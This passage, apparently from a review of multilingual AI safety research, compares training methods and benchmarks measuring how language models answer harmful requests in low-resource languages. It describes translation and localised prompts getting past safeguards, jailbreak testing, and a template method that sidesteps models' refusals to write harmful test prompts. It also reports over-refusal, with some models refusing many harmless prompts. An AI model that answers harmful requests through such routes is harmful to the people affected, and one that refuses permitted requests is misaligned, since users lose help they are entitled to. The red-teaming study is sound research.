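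In Chinese, Indonesian and Korean, all three methods improved on SFT, and CRPO improved most. In Swahili and Bengali, DPO and CLO made all three models (Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral 7B) worse, and CRPO beat SFT in only three of the six combinations of language and model. CRPO succeeded most clearly with Llama 3 in Swahili. It did not beat SFT in either language with Llama 2, an older model trained on less text in both. The English original thus seems to help a model use the ability it already has in a language, but not to make up for a lack of training in it.

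In its own paper, CLO beat a combination of SFT and DPO in the target language in all 30 comparisons, but here it lost 12 of 15. This is partly because the two papers use the same name for different baselines. The earlier paper ran DPO on pairs that differed only in language, while the later one used pairs that differed in quality. The translations were also probably better in the later paper. If SFT alone already taught the model to answer in Swahili, there was little left for CLO to improve.

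The ranking alone does not explain CRPO's success. With a different ranking loss, PRO, Llama 3 won only 11.8% of comparisons in Swahili, although its answers were generally in the right language. The order of the four answers also had a different effect in Swahili. Putting the worse Swahili answer above the better English one raised the Swahili win rate from 61.9% to 67.4%, but lowered the win rate in Chinese, Korean and Indonesian by about 2 points. Pushing the model to answer in the right language apparently matters more for languages it is less likely to use.

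The same GPT-5 model translated the training data and judged the answers, but a separate reward model also scored CRPO's answers highest in 11 of 12 comparisons. Neither CLO nor CRPO has been tested for safety. This kind of ranking might work well for refusals because it would penalise English refusals to Swahili prompts, where the consistency loss is weak.

### Whether English is the right standard

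After MPO, Llama 3.1 was safer in Chinese and Arabic than in English, even though it also became much safer in English. A model's safety in English therefore does not cap its safety in other languages. But the English originals determine which requests the model practises on and which answer counts as correct, so a mistake in them carries over to every other language. Zhang and colleagues showed in *CM-Align* that poor English references are common enough to reduce the gains from training.

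Zhao and colleagues defend carrying over English behaviour by arguing that safety guidelines are universal, because companies such as OpenAI and Meta hold all users to the same policies, and that doing so therefore imposes no particular culture. This argument is persuasive for requests such as help with building a bomb, but weaker where laws and customs differ. German law restricts the display of Nazi symbols that American law protects, so a model that treats a request for a poster of these symbols identically in both languages is bound to be wrong by one country's standard. Zhao and colleagues leave aligning models with differing cultural values to later work. *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (2024) treats global and local preferences as separate things for a model to satisfy.

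Some harms have no English original. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a test in Hausa in which GPT-OSS-20B presented toxic local products as safe. Translated English pairs are unlikely to cover those products, and even if one did, the English gap might be no larger than the Hausa one. They also cite a moderation system for Singapore that performed worse when its developers trained it on naively translated data.

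An objective that rewards consistency between languages does not necessarily make a model safer. One measure Bu and colleagues use is the variance of the safe-answer rate across languages. For Qwen2.5, it fell from 13.1 to 0.45 under SDRRL, an earlier method that fine-tunes a model on translations of its own English answers. But the share of safe answers in English also fell, from 93.3% to 57.2%, so part of the drop in variance came from making the model less safe in English.

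## Benchmark measurements of released models

In the training experiments, researchers knew what they had changed and could compare a model before and after. Most people use released models, whose developers publish little about how much text or safety training each language received. Benchmarks can still measure the size of the gaps between languages in these models.

### Knowledge scores relative to English

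Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a documentation page for developers, lists Global-MMLU scores for the company's current models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. Global-MMLU extends MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam in academic and professional subjects, to 42 languages. Each score is a percentage of the same model's English score. An older version of the page listed results for five earlier Claude models or settings on MMLU questions that professionals had translated into 14 languages.

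The table gives the highest and lowest of those five scores for each of five languages. Converting a relative score into an error rate requires the English accuracy, so the last three columns use the highest score and an assumed English accuracy of 90% or 95%.

| Language | Highest, relative to English | Lowest, relative to English | Gap in points, if English is 90% | Error ratio, if English is 90% | Error ratio, if English is 95% |
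|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 96.9% | 93.5% | 2.8 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Hindi | 96.8% | 92.4% | 2.9 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Bengali | 95.7% | 90.4% | 3.9 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Swahili | 91.1% | 78.3% | 8.0 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| Yoruba | 80.3% | 52.7% | 17.7 | 2.8 | 4.7 |

A relative score of 80.3% could mean that a Yoruba speaker gets nearly three times as many wrong answers as an English speaker, or nearly five times as many, depending on the model's English score. As models approach a perfect score in English, the error ratio grows even if the relative score stays the same.

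Low relative scores also look better than they are, because MMLU questions have four options and a model that knew no Yoruba would still get about 25% right by guessing. If the lowest-scoring Claude model got 80% right in English, it got 42% right in Yoruba. That is 17 points above guessing, less than a third of its 55-point margin in English.

A multiple-choice test doesn't measure how well a model writes. In experiments by Lee, Hong and colleagues, CLO improved Llama 3's answers to Swahili prompts far more than its score on a Swahili reading test.

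### Web text and untested languages

The usual explanation for scores like these is a shortage of text. In the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (August 2026), the economist Daniel Gerszon Mahler compared how many speakers and how many web addresses each language has. English accounts for nearly half of all web addresses. Languages of low- and middle-income countries, even those with hundreds of millions of speakers, have far fewer than their numbers of speakers would suggest. Mahler therefore expects AI models to be less accurate and less useful in those languages.

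The analysis contains no model scores, and the older Claude results only partly fit it. Yoruba and Swahili lagged, but Hindi and Bengali, which both have hundreds of millions of speakers and a small share of the web, came within about a point of Japanese. The web is so large that even a small share of it may be enough text for a model to pass this kind of exam.

Most of the world's languages have no benchmark scores. Joshi and colleagues put 2,413 languages in their two lowest resource classes. Global-MMLU covers only 42 languages, not all of them from those classes, so it misses at least 98% of the languages in them. Bhojpuri, which tens of millions of people speak in India and Nepal, is not among the 42. The missing languages are mostly the ones with the least text, so an average over the tested languages probably understates the gap.

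### Three gaps in one model

Safety scores depend heavily on the choice of prompts and what counts as a failure. Three teams have tested Meta's Llama 3.1 8B in English and Bengali, each with a different benchmark. Zhao and colleagues used MultiJail. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) covers 12 languages and uses XSTest, which mixes harmful prompts with harmless ones that resemble them. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) covers six languages and uses HarmBench.

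| Harmful prompts | What counts as a failure | English | Bengali | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiJail | anything but a meaningful refusal | 14.6% | 49.5% | 34.9 | 3.4 |
| XSTest | no refusal | 2.5% | 19.4% | 16.9 | 7.8 |
| HarmBench | a reply that a safety classifier labels unsafe | 0% | 10.7% | 10.7 | undefined |

The gap in percentage points is three times as large on MultiJail as on HarmBench, but MultiJail shows the smallest disparity when measured as a ratio. Part of the difference comes from confused replies, which Zhao and colleagues count as unsafe. The HarmBench figures are based on only 75 prompts per language. Llama answered eight of them unsafely in Bengali and none in English, but the sample is so small that its true rate of unsafe answers in English could still be about 4%.

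Across Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, Llama gave unsafe answers to 35 of 375 HarmBench prompts, or 9.3%. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* contrasts this with the 79% that Yong, Menghini and Bach measured on GPT-4 in 2023, and finds the drop consistent with two more years of multilingual safety training. Models may well have improved, but these two rates don't show by how much, because the older one counts a prompt as a failure if it got an unsafe answer in any of several low-resource languages. By that rule, Llama's rate would be between 11%, if the unsafe answers in the five languages came from the same prompts, and 47%, if no prompt got an unsafe answer in more than one language.

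A test made up only of harmful prompts can miss a gap between languages. On XSTest, Qwen2.5 7B refused harmful prompts about equally often in every language, but its rate of refusing safe prompts rose from 6.4% in English to between 13.0% and 23.7% in the other languages, which made it less useful to speakers of those languages. Llama did show a gap on harmful prompts, refusing 97.5% in English and 69.5% in Turkish, and the drop from English was statistically significant in 9 of 11 languages.

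Translating replies before grading them can also change the result. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), graders labelled 46.6% of a sample of Igbo replies harmful in the original and 57.1% after translation, and the two labels agreed on only 72.4% of replies. The paper's main experiment shows that a language gap can affect even people who write only in English. Users made harmful requests in English, and the model retrieved a web page either in English or in translation. Closed models refused 49.1% of the time with English pages and 43.2% with translated ones. The refusal rate fell from 21.6% to 14.1% for open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, but barely changed for those with 27 to 31 billion.

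### A joint test by nine governments and institutions

Human graders can catch some of these errors, but finding graders for many languages is expensive. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test for which a network of AI safety institutes and government offices pooled their graders. The participants came from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom.

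The full test has 699 English prompts covering privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules). The institutes translated the prompts into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu, though only in part for some languages, and native speakers checked the translations. Two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, answered the prompts. The report calls them A and B without revealing which is which. A third language model graded every reply, and human annotators reviewed the grades and overrode those they disagreed with. An acceptable reply had to be both safe and relevant.

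On average, 85.1% of model A's replies and 73.7% of model B's were acceptable. Scores in other languages were mostly slightly lower than in English, by at most about 10 to 15 points. This was true even of Mandarin and Japanese, which have plenty of text. Both models were weakest against jailbreaking, where at least one of them gave acceptable replies only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Swahili. The two models differed by up to 31 points in Swahili, about twice the largest gap between English and any other language.

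Human and machine graders disagreed on 18.9% of Japanese replies and 15.0% of Telugu ones, rates as large as the gaps between languages. In the most common disagreement, the machine grader accepted a reply that opened with a warning but then gave harmful information. Using only the machine grader could easily have given the wrong size for the language gaps.

Human grading has its own weakness because each language had different annotators and often a different legal setting. The Canadian team graded Cantonese replies from the standpoint of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. The copyright on T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* has expired in Canada, so a prompt meant to test for copyright violations no longer asked for anything illegal. Cantonese has over 85 million native speakers, but the team found only one open model whose documentation explicitly claims to support it. Machine translations into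 Cantonese also repeatedly slipped into Mandarin.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an association of AI companies, warns that safety training can degrade outside English and cites the joint test. The test supports only a modest version of that warning because it covered two older models, and each model answered each prompt only once, apart from some checks in English, Japanese and Mandarin.

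### Separating the model, the prompt and the language

An unsafe answer in Swahili might come from a weak model, a difficult prompt, the language in general, or something about that prompt in Swahili. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tried to separate these causes with item response theory, a method from exam scoring. It estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty from many students' answers to many questions. Here the students are language models, the questions are prompts, and a safe answer counts as correct.

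The team, at Stanford University, tested 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. Running most of them at several settings for how random their answers are gave 61 configurations. Each answered the 315 MultiJail prompts in 10 languages 10 times, for a total of 1.9 million replies, which GPT-5.2 graded. From the grades, the team estimated four main quantities:

- **Overall robustness** (θ) is how reliably a model answers safely in general.
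- **Prompt hardness** (β) is how difficult a prompt is to answer safely in English.
- **Language difficulty** (γ) is how much harder a language makes all prompts, for all models.
- **The prompt-specific language gap** (τ) is any further difficulty that one prompt has in one language.

They combine into the probability of a safe answer:

P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The formula has two other, smaller terms. δ accounts for a particular model being better or worse in a particular language, and α measures how sharply a prompt separates safe models from unsafe ones. In English, γ, τ and δ are zero.

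If a model has θ = 2, a prompt has β = 0.5 and α = 2, and δ is zero, the probability of a safe answer in English is σ(3), or 95%. In a language with γ = 0.5, it falls to σ(2), or 88%. If a mistranslation or an unfamiliar concept also adds a τ of 1.5, it falls further to σ(−1), or 27%. An ordinary unsafe-response rate would average these cases together.

The method cannot easily separate γ from τ. If every Swahili prompt were one unit harder than its English original, the cause could be one gap for Swahili as a whole or 315 prompt-specific gaps of the same size. The team therefore chose 40 anchor prompts that behaved similarly in all languages, held their τ close to zero, and used a statistical assumption that pulls most other gaps towards zero. These choices affect the details. When the team replaced English with other languages as the reference, two lists of the 100 largest gaps shared only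 about 55 entries on average.

After adjusting for language difficulty, 44% of the remaining prompts were harder in Javanese than in English, and 34% were harder in Swahili than in English. In the other seven languages, the share ranged from 17% to 27%. Language and type of harm together explained only 8.2% of the variation in τ, so most of these gaps are specific to individual prompts. A test with different prompts could rank the languages differently.

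The team also tested how well the method predicts replies it has not seen, using a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The method scored 0.94 when random replies were missing and 0.875 when an entire language was missing. In the second case, it has to rely mainly on which model is answering and how hard the prompt is in English, and those two facts are evidently enough for fairly accurate predictions. When all of one company's models were missing, a simple table of each prompt's average in each language did better than the method, scoring 0.863 against 0.834.

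In low-resource languages, the same model also more often gave a safe answer to a question on one try and an unsafe answer to the same question on the next. Results from asking each question only once are therefore noisiest in the languages where researchers most want to measure a gap.

### Models that are less safe in English

In 22 of the 61 configurations, English was the least safe of the 10 languages. Across xAI's Grok configurations, the unsafe-response rate was 22.0% in English, compared with 15.4% in Javanese, 14.7% in Swahili and 12.3% in Bengali. In versions of Grok that don't write out their reasoning first, the rate was 35.4% in English and 18.8% in Bengali. OpenAI's models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, which is the more familiar pattern.

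The 22 configurations are not fully independent, because sixteen are versions of Grok at different settings, four are versions of one DeepSeek model and two are Claude models. Counting only one setting per model gives 6 out of 16, which is almost the same share. The pattern comes from a few developers.

Models may seem safer in Bengali because they don't understand the question. Zhang, Patel and colleagues had another language model look for confused replies from Grok and found them in about 2% of answers in the three low-resource languages. With those replies removed, Grok was still 6 to 10 points less safe in English than in those languages, which rules out obvious confusion as the main cause. But the check counted any refusal of a harmful request as a sign of understanding, so it would have missed a model that refuses whenever it is unsure what a prompt means. Bu and colleagues noticed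 that behaviour in a model they had trained.

*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) tests six models on 400 prompts in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, with human labels for both comprehension and harm. Most models refused less often and gave more harmful answers outside English. Where comprehension was poor, models appeared safe largely because they failed to engage with the prompt. In Yoruba, poor comprehension was the main limit on what the models did, regardless of their safety training.

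Another explanation is that people wrote the MultiJail prompts in English, and the originals may be more effective than their translations. Zhang, Patel and colleagues consider this unlikely, partly because they found the same pattern on XSafety, a dataset translated by a different method, where 22 of 53 configurations were least safe in English. However, XSafety also relies on translated prompts, and the group of configurations that were least safe in English changed, gaining eight of OpenAI's and losing eight of Grok's. The pattern is evidently not limited to one dataset, but whether a given model shows it depends on the prompts.

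Other tests have also found models less safe in English than in some other languages. In the joint test, the rate of acceptable replies to privacy prompts was lower in English than in the best other language, by about 8 points for model A and 14 for model B. English replies often began with a caution followed by an attempt to help anyway. Neuwinger and colleagues found that the Llama model they tested was most vulnerable in English, unlike Olmo and both versions of Apertus. One possible explanation, which no one has tested directly, is that some developers have trained their models to be especially helpful in English, and that this extra helpfulness, like refusals, carries over poorly to other languages.

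The models in the Stanford study were mostly small or fast ones from 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, so their rates are a poor guide to those of a flagship model from late 2026. The result still refutes the assumption that a model must be safest in English.

### Prompts that are safe in English and unsafe in translation

*Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, 2026) reports a much broader test that seems to support the opposite conclusion, covering ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages. Of the prompts a model had answered safely in English, it answered an average of 21.9% to 44.4% unsafely after translation, depending on the model. The highest rates were concentrated in certain language families, which were broadly the same for all ten models.

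The study comes from Welo Data, which sells training data and evaluation services to AI developers and employs Fernando Migone as its vice president of research and innovation (Welo Data, 2026). The company had already announced what appears to be an earlier version of the study, with its data scientist David Harper as lead author (Welo Data, 2025). Welo Data benefits if developers conclude that they need more multilingual safety data, though that doesn't make the numbers wrong.

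Migone counts only prompts with a safe English answer, to exclude failures unrelated to translation, but the resulting rate can be above zero even when there is no language gap. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers at random to 5% of prompts in English and 5% in Igbo. Of 1,000 prompts, it answers 950 safely in English, and about 48 of those get an unsafe answer in Igbo, a conditional rate of 5%. Starting from the prompts with safe Igbo answers and counting unsafe English ones would also give 5%.

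In the joint test, replies that were acceptable only in English were about as common as replies acceptable only in Cantonese, so the overall rates of acceptable replies in the two languages were about the same. Counting only the first kind would have made Cantonese look less safe.

However, random failures are unlikely to explain all of Migone's result. If a model's unsafe-response rate in English is e and its conditional rate is c, then its rate in the other languages is at least (1 − e) × c, and there must be a gap whenever this is larger than e. For the model at 21.9%, this happens when its English rate is below 18%, and for the one at 44.4%, when it is below 31%. In the Stanford study, every configuration except some of Grok's had an average unsafe-response rate below 12%. Unless Migone's English prompts were much more effective than Stanford's at eliciting unsafe responses, most of the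 ten models probably had a real gap. It would be smaller than the headline figures, though, because part of the conditional rate could come from inconsistency.

The conditional rate is also a poor way to rank models, because each model is scored on a different set of prompts. Suppose 70 prompts are easy and 30 are hard. Model A answers all 100 safely in English but fails on 7 easy and 18 hard ones after translation, so its conditional rate is 25%. Model B fails on all 30 hard prompts in both languages, and on 14 of the easy ones after translation. Only the 70 easy prompts count for B, so its conditional rate is 20%. B looks better, even though it gave 44 unsafe answers after translation and A gave 25.

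Migone reports that the rankings are unstable. Three ways of applying the condition should all estimate the same quantity, but nine of the ten models changed rank between them, even though the replies were the same. A claim that one of these models is safer than another across languages therefore shouldn't rest on this measure alone.

The other major caveat is that the ranking of languages may partly reflect the translation system, because unsafe answers were most common in language families where the translations also tended to be garbled. The differences between models in their responses to those languages are better established, since they remained under every statistical control that Migone applied. *Global Security Blind Spots*, Welo Data's own summary, presents the result more simply, as evidence that translation is often enough to bypass a model's safeguards.

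### What benchmark scores leave open about causes

The Stanford team had native speakers rate the MultiJail translations in Chinese, Thai and Bengali. The speakers rated 40 of the 945 translations poor or unintelligible and found noticeable problems in another 66. Some errors made a harmful request look harmless. One Bengali translation turned a question about stealing a car into one about warming it up. Models that answered such questions may have been responding sensibly to the translated text.

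Zhang, Patel and colleagues conclude that translation quality is only a minor factor, because it explains about 1% of the variation in τ. But τ is what remains after the method removes each language's overall difficulty, γ. If a translator made every Javanese prompt slightly vague, the method would count the effect as part of γ, along with any shortage of pretraining data, any lack of safety training in Javanese and any bias in how GPT-5.2 grades it. The 1% figure therefore shows that bad translations rarely explain why one prompt has a larger gap than another in the same language, but not how much they contribute to the gap between languages.

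The apparent link between physical harm and larger gaps may come largely from one badly translated question about a car. Among the 100 largest gaps, prompts about theft had the highest average τ of any category, at 4.0, compared with 2.2 for discrimination. The team connects this to earlier evidence that language models represent physical concepts less consistently across languages than abstract ones. But the car question accounts for at least eight of the 18 theft entries, and without those eight the theft average is 2.1. Fraud, which is hardly physical, also averages slightly more than weapons.

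Cultural differences may explain some of the gaps that translation errors don't. Native speakers reviewed 30 prompts with perfect translations and unusually large gaps, and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. For example, a prompt might refer to an American institution, or sound less threatening in the other language. Without the same check on prompts with small gaps, we can't tell whether 12 out of 30 is unusual. Neuwinger and colleagues also found that rewriting prompts for the local culture can change unsafe-response rates in either direction.

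GPT-5.2 judged 45 of the 315 English prompts in MultiJail, a benchmark of harmful prompts, to be mostly or entirely open to a harmless reading. One is a question about how to prevent criminals from using the writer's credit card. Refusing to answer it is scored as safe, just as refusing to help a criminal is, so models can look safer than they are in languages where they refuse more readily.

The choice of grader adds further uncertainty. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced GPT-5.2 as the grader, the unsafe-response rate of GPT-4o mini rose from 6.6% to 9.7%. That increase is larger than the gap between the safest and least safe OpenAI configurations in the study.

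With better prompts and graders, researchers could measure the gaps more accurately, but they still couldn't tell from the scores how a developer had trained the model. Claude's low scores in Yoruba could come from too little Yoruba training text, or from plenty of it that was poor in quality. Grok's high unsafe-response rate in English could come from its training data, from deliberate choices about helpfulness, or from both. To separate such causes, researchers have to compare models that differ in only one of them.

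## Tests with localised prompts and native speakers

Most of the benchmarks described so far consist of translated English prompts, so they can't fully separate the effect of a language from the effect of translation. Some researchers have therefore rewritten prompts for the target culture, collected text that local people wrote, or asked native speakers to check the data.

### What translation can lose

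A translation can get the meaning wrong even after native speakers have edited it. *Pak3H* (Hashmat, Naseem and Raza, 2026) adapted three English benchmarks for Urdu speakers in Pakistan. One quiz question describes a celebrity who gained a cult following, but the published Urdu version, a machine translation edited by native speakers, uses a phrase that means "sectarian follower".

A translation can also be correct but unnatural. Spanish speakers "take" a decision (*tomar una decisión*) rather than "make" one, so a Spanish reader would understand *hacer una decisión* but suspect that it came from English. Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* that machine-translated text is full of odd word pairings and simplified sentences. A test made of such text measures how a model responds to language that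 the model's users don't write.

Third, translated data lacks local context. One English question in Hashmat and colleagues' data asks when children can stay home alone, and the answer cites American paediatricians, who advise against it before the age of 12. The Pakistani version explains that the penal code sets no age, although it forbids parents to abandon a child under 12. It adds that relatives or domestic staff often keep an eye on children. Even a perfect translation of the American answer would be a poor answer for a parent in Lahore.

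### How far better translation closes the gap

Six undergraduates at Pakistani universities, all native speakers of both Urdu and English, adapted the Urdu data. They sorted 17,846 items by whether translation was enough, and it was for 85% of them. The rest depended on the place, and made up 8% of everyday instructions, 16% of safety items and 34% of questions that test truthfulness. For example, one original question was whether people are richer on average in Japan than in the United States, and the answer is no. The adapted question compares India with Pakistan, and the answer is yes.

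The team translated everything with NLLB-1.3B, and the students then corrected the Urdu using a government dictionary. The table compares the corrected Urdu with the English original and the uncorrected machine translation.

| Measure | English | Urdu, raw translation | Urdu, edited and adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness and informativeness, GPT-4o-mini | 70.2% | 47.8% | 50.6% |
| Win rate against reference answers, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 34.6% | 26.2% | 29.3% |
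| Answers that a safety classifier flagged | 74.1% | 93.1% | 88.7% |

Editing recovered 2.8 of the 22.4 points lost on truthfulness and 3.1 of the 8.5 lost on helpfulness. Most of the gap remained even with better Urdu, which suggests that the models are weaker in the language. However, the comparison may understate the benefit of editing because the edited questions are also about Pakistan, which may make them harder.

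The gap was wider on adapted items than on items that only needed translation. For Llama 3 70B, the win rate was 14.1 points lower in Urdu than in English on adapted items and 5.9 points lower on the others. For GPT-4o-mini, the two figures were nearly the same (7.4 and 6.7). The adapted group has only 335 items, and its reference answers changed along with the questions, so the models' answers were also compared with different references.

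The safety row is weak evidence of how models behave. The classifier was given existing questions and answers from BeaverTails, an English safety dataset, not new ones written by a model, although Hashmat and colleagues attribute the rise to model failures. Most of the answers differed only in language, and the classifier flagged them most often in the roughest Urdu. It agreed with human labels on 88% of the Urdu items the team checked, compared with 92% in English, so its errors could account for much of the increase.

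Shukla, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation?*, collected new replies from three models to 280 English prompts and their machine translations into Hindi, Marathi, Assamese, Kannada and Gujarati. Students fluent in these languages checked and corrected the translations. On average, the models gave unsafe answers to 4.7% of prompts in English, 6.1% in Hindi, about 10% in Marathi and Assamese, and 21% to 22% in Kannada and Gujarati. Mistranslation alone can't easily explain a gap this large after correction, though the team doesn't report how many errors the students missed.

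Many replies were neither unsafe nor refusals. One model answered a harmful request in Kannada by describing the language and praising the silk and sandalwood of the state where people speak it. On average, such replies made up 56% of the total in English, 50% in Hindi and 58% in Kannada, which doesn't support Shukla and colleagues' claim that they are much more common outside English. Half of the prompts came from a dataset designed for models that also see images, which may be why so many replies in every language didn't address the request.

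### How MSafeTemp makes three versions of one request

Native speakers can adapt prompts well, but few teams can recruit them for dozens of languages, and language models often refuse to do the work. To get around this, Neuwinger and colleagues at ETH Zurich built their dataset, MSafeTemp, by removing the words that make a prompt harmful, translating the rest, and then filling the gaps.

One HarmBench prompt, for example, asks for a message that encourages students to bully a classmate. The procedure is as follows:

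1. Google's Gemma-4-31B replaces the harmful words with labelled slots, here for a group, an activity and a victim. A second model checks that the resulting template makes sense.
2. Gemma translates the text around the slots and writes two paraphrases. It rarely refuses, because an empty template is not harmful.
3. Gemma fills the slots with generic harmful content, up to five times for each template. These are the translated prompts.
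4. It fills them again with harmless content, so that the message might invite neighbours to a street party. The result is a harmless twin, which has much the same wording and should get an answer.
5. Where possible, it fills a slot with the name of a real local group, event or institution. This makes a localised prompt.

Gemma rewrites each sentence around the new words, because pasting them in would break the grammar of languages such as Zulu and Korean. The local names come from a "cultural card" for each language, which typically lists a few dozen. A judge model rejects names that don't fit the sentence. Only about 27% of templates could take a local name.

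The team expanded the 200 HarmBench prompts into 216,486 test prompts in 60 languages. For training, they started from 2,500 prompts in another English dataset, WildGuardMix, and produced 1.8 million prompts in 44 languages. They set aside a fifth of the original prompts, and everything derived from them, for testing.

Most of the local knowledge comes from a language model. Gemma wrote the cards and Google's Gemini checked them, while people reviewed only the cards for a few languages that the researchers knew. Each prompt also keeps the harm label of its English original, so the method can put local names into a request but can't reveal a kind of harm that the English dataset lacks.

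### Unsafe answers and refusals in 60 languages

The table gives results on the HarmBench prompts. The second column covers the English templates after refilling, which shows the procedure's effect before any translation. The last column gives over-refusal, measured on the harmless twins.

| Model | English originals | English templates | Translated | Localised | Harmless twins refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
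| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 31.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5% | 6.0% | 4.2% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 11.9% | 4.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0% | 8.0% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 7.7% |
| Apertus-8B | 8.5% | 6.8% | 10.1% | 12.2% | 10.2% |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5% | 5.3% | 13.0% | 6.0% | 5.3% |
| Apertus-1.5-8B | 0.0% | 0.3% | 1.9% | 1.8% | 25.1% |

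Olmo is the clearest case of safety in English not carrying over to other languages. It was almost perfectly safe in English, but its unsafe-response rate was about 25% in Albanian, Bengali and Greek. Qwen's rate stayed at or below 1.2% in every language, including Zulu and Yoruba. Qwen also refused few of these harmless twins, although it refused 17.0% of those made from WildGuardMix. A large gap between languages is therefore avoidable, at least for direct requests of this kind.

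Llama's rate of unsafe answers falls from 13.0% on the original English prompts to 5.3% in translation. Most of this drop occurs within English, between the originals and the refilled templates, so translation isn't responsible for it. The rate also varies widely between languages. In 15 languages, Llama gave unsafe answers more often than the 8.0% on English templates, including 16.0% in Yoruba and 14.5% in Japanese.

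The refusals show what lies behind much of this spread. The table compares two models in five languages, using the English templates for English.

| Language | Llama-3.3-70B, unsafe | Llama-3.3-70B, twins refused | Apertus-1.5-8B, unsafe | Apertus-1.5-8B, twins refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 8.0% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 33.0% |
| Dutch | 0.4% | 27.8% | 0.5% | 25.2% |
| Turkish | 11.5% | 2.6% | 1.6% | 21.8% |
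| Hausa | 11.0% | 4.6% | 11.1% | 0.0% |
| Yoruba | 16.0% | 0.3% | 15.5% | 3.1% |

Llama looks very safe in Dutch because it refuses so many requests there, including more than a quarter of the harmless twins. In Yoruba it refuses almost no harmless requests and answers many more harmful ones. Apertus refuses a third of the harmless twins in English and hardly any in Hausa. The models seem to differ a good deal between languages in how readily they refuse any request, harmful or not.

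This complicates the "dual curse" that Lucas and colleagues describe, in which speakers of low-resource languages get both more harmful answers and more refusals of legitimate questions. In these results, more of one problem more often comes with less of the other. Even GPT-OSS, which refused 36.3% of the harmless twins in English, refused 17.4% in Amharic and 20.4% in Zulu. As evidence for the extra refusals, Lucas and colleagues rely largely on the lower rate of relevant answers that Shen and colleagues found, but that study used harmful prompts and did not measure false refusals. Speakers of these languages may still be worse off, because a confused answer to a harmless question doesn't help them but isn't counted as a refusal.

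Small changes in the filled-in words also affected whether the model answered safely. Apertus-70B gave at least one unsafe answer for 29.9% of templates when the team used every generic version of each template, but for only 12.3% when the team used just the first version. A benchmark with one wording per request can therefore miss more than half of the requests that a model sometimes answers unsafely.

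### Whether local names expose new failures

Most models gave fewer unsafe answers to localised prompts than to translated ones, which is surprising if safety training overlooks local harms. The mix of topics may explain part of the difference, because the translated averages cover all templates, while only about a quarter of the templates could take a local name. Apertus-70B was weakest on cybercrime, where it answered 24.9% of translated requests unsafely. Software flaws have the same names everywhere, so the localised set may contain few cybercrime requests. If so, the model's unsafe rate would be lower on that set even if local names made no difference.

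A smaller test supports this reading. In 12 languages, Neuwinger and colleagues compared generic prompts with local ones that made the same requests in otherwise the same wording. Local names hardly changed how often the models answered unsafely. Apertus-8B gave unsafe answers to 11.2% of the generic prompts and 13.1% of the local ones, while Olmo did so for 14.0% of the generic prompts and 13.3% of the local ones.

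Localising the prompts did change which requests failed. Of the requests that got an unsafe answer in at least one version, fewer than half got one in both, and about 45% of the rest failed only in the local version. Neuwinger and colleagues conclude that localisation finds failures that translation can't. But the split would probably be close to half even if local names had no special effect, because a model's answers also vary between generic versions of the same request. Comparing two sets of generic prompts would show how much variation is normal.

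Individual cases are more convincing. Olmo-3-7B refused all five generic German versions of the bullying request, including one about football fans and a referee. But it complied when the request named a real far-right movement and used that movement's term of abuse for naturalised citizens. The model may not have recognised what either term meant, and a prompt translated from English would never have contained them.

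In Hausa, seven of the eight models gave more unsafe answers to localised prompts than to translated ones, which the averages also don't show. The rate rose from 11.1% to 38.6% for Apertus-1.5-8B, from 11.0% to 19.9% for Llama and from 5.8% to 10.2% for Gemma. Apertus-1.5 also did worse on localised prompts in Amharic, Swahili and Yoruba, although its average over all languages barely changed. Local knowledge may matter most in languages where models have the least of it. But no Hausa speaker took part in the team's human study, so odd wording in the prompts could also have contributed.

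### What native speakers thought of the prompts

The raters were professionals in AI safety, content moderation or related work. Fifteen submissions covered 11 languages, all European except Chinese, with 40 prompts in each. The average scores were 4.43 out of 5 for naturalness and 4.46 for cultural fit. Greek (3.38 and 3.23) and French scored much lower, each with a single rater. We can learn little from these figures about languages such as Yoruba or Nepali, where machine translation is usually weaker.

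The raters agreed with 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the harmless ones. They judged 19% of the supposedly harmless prompts to be harmful and were unsure about another 12%, often because a fictional or softened version still seemed to ask for something harmful. If 19% of all the supposedly harmless prompts were in fact harmful and GPT-OSS refused every one of them, it would still have refused about 16% of the rest, so it was too cautious even then.

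Native speakers of the same language can disagree about what counts as harm. The two Ukrainian raters agreed on 27 of 40 labels, while the two German raters agreed on 39.

### Training on harmful prompts and their harmless twins

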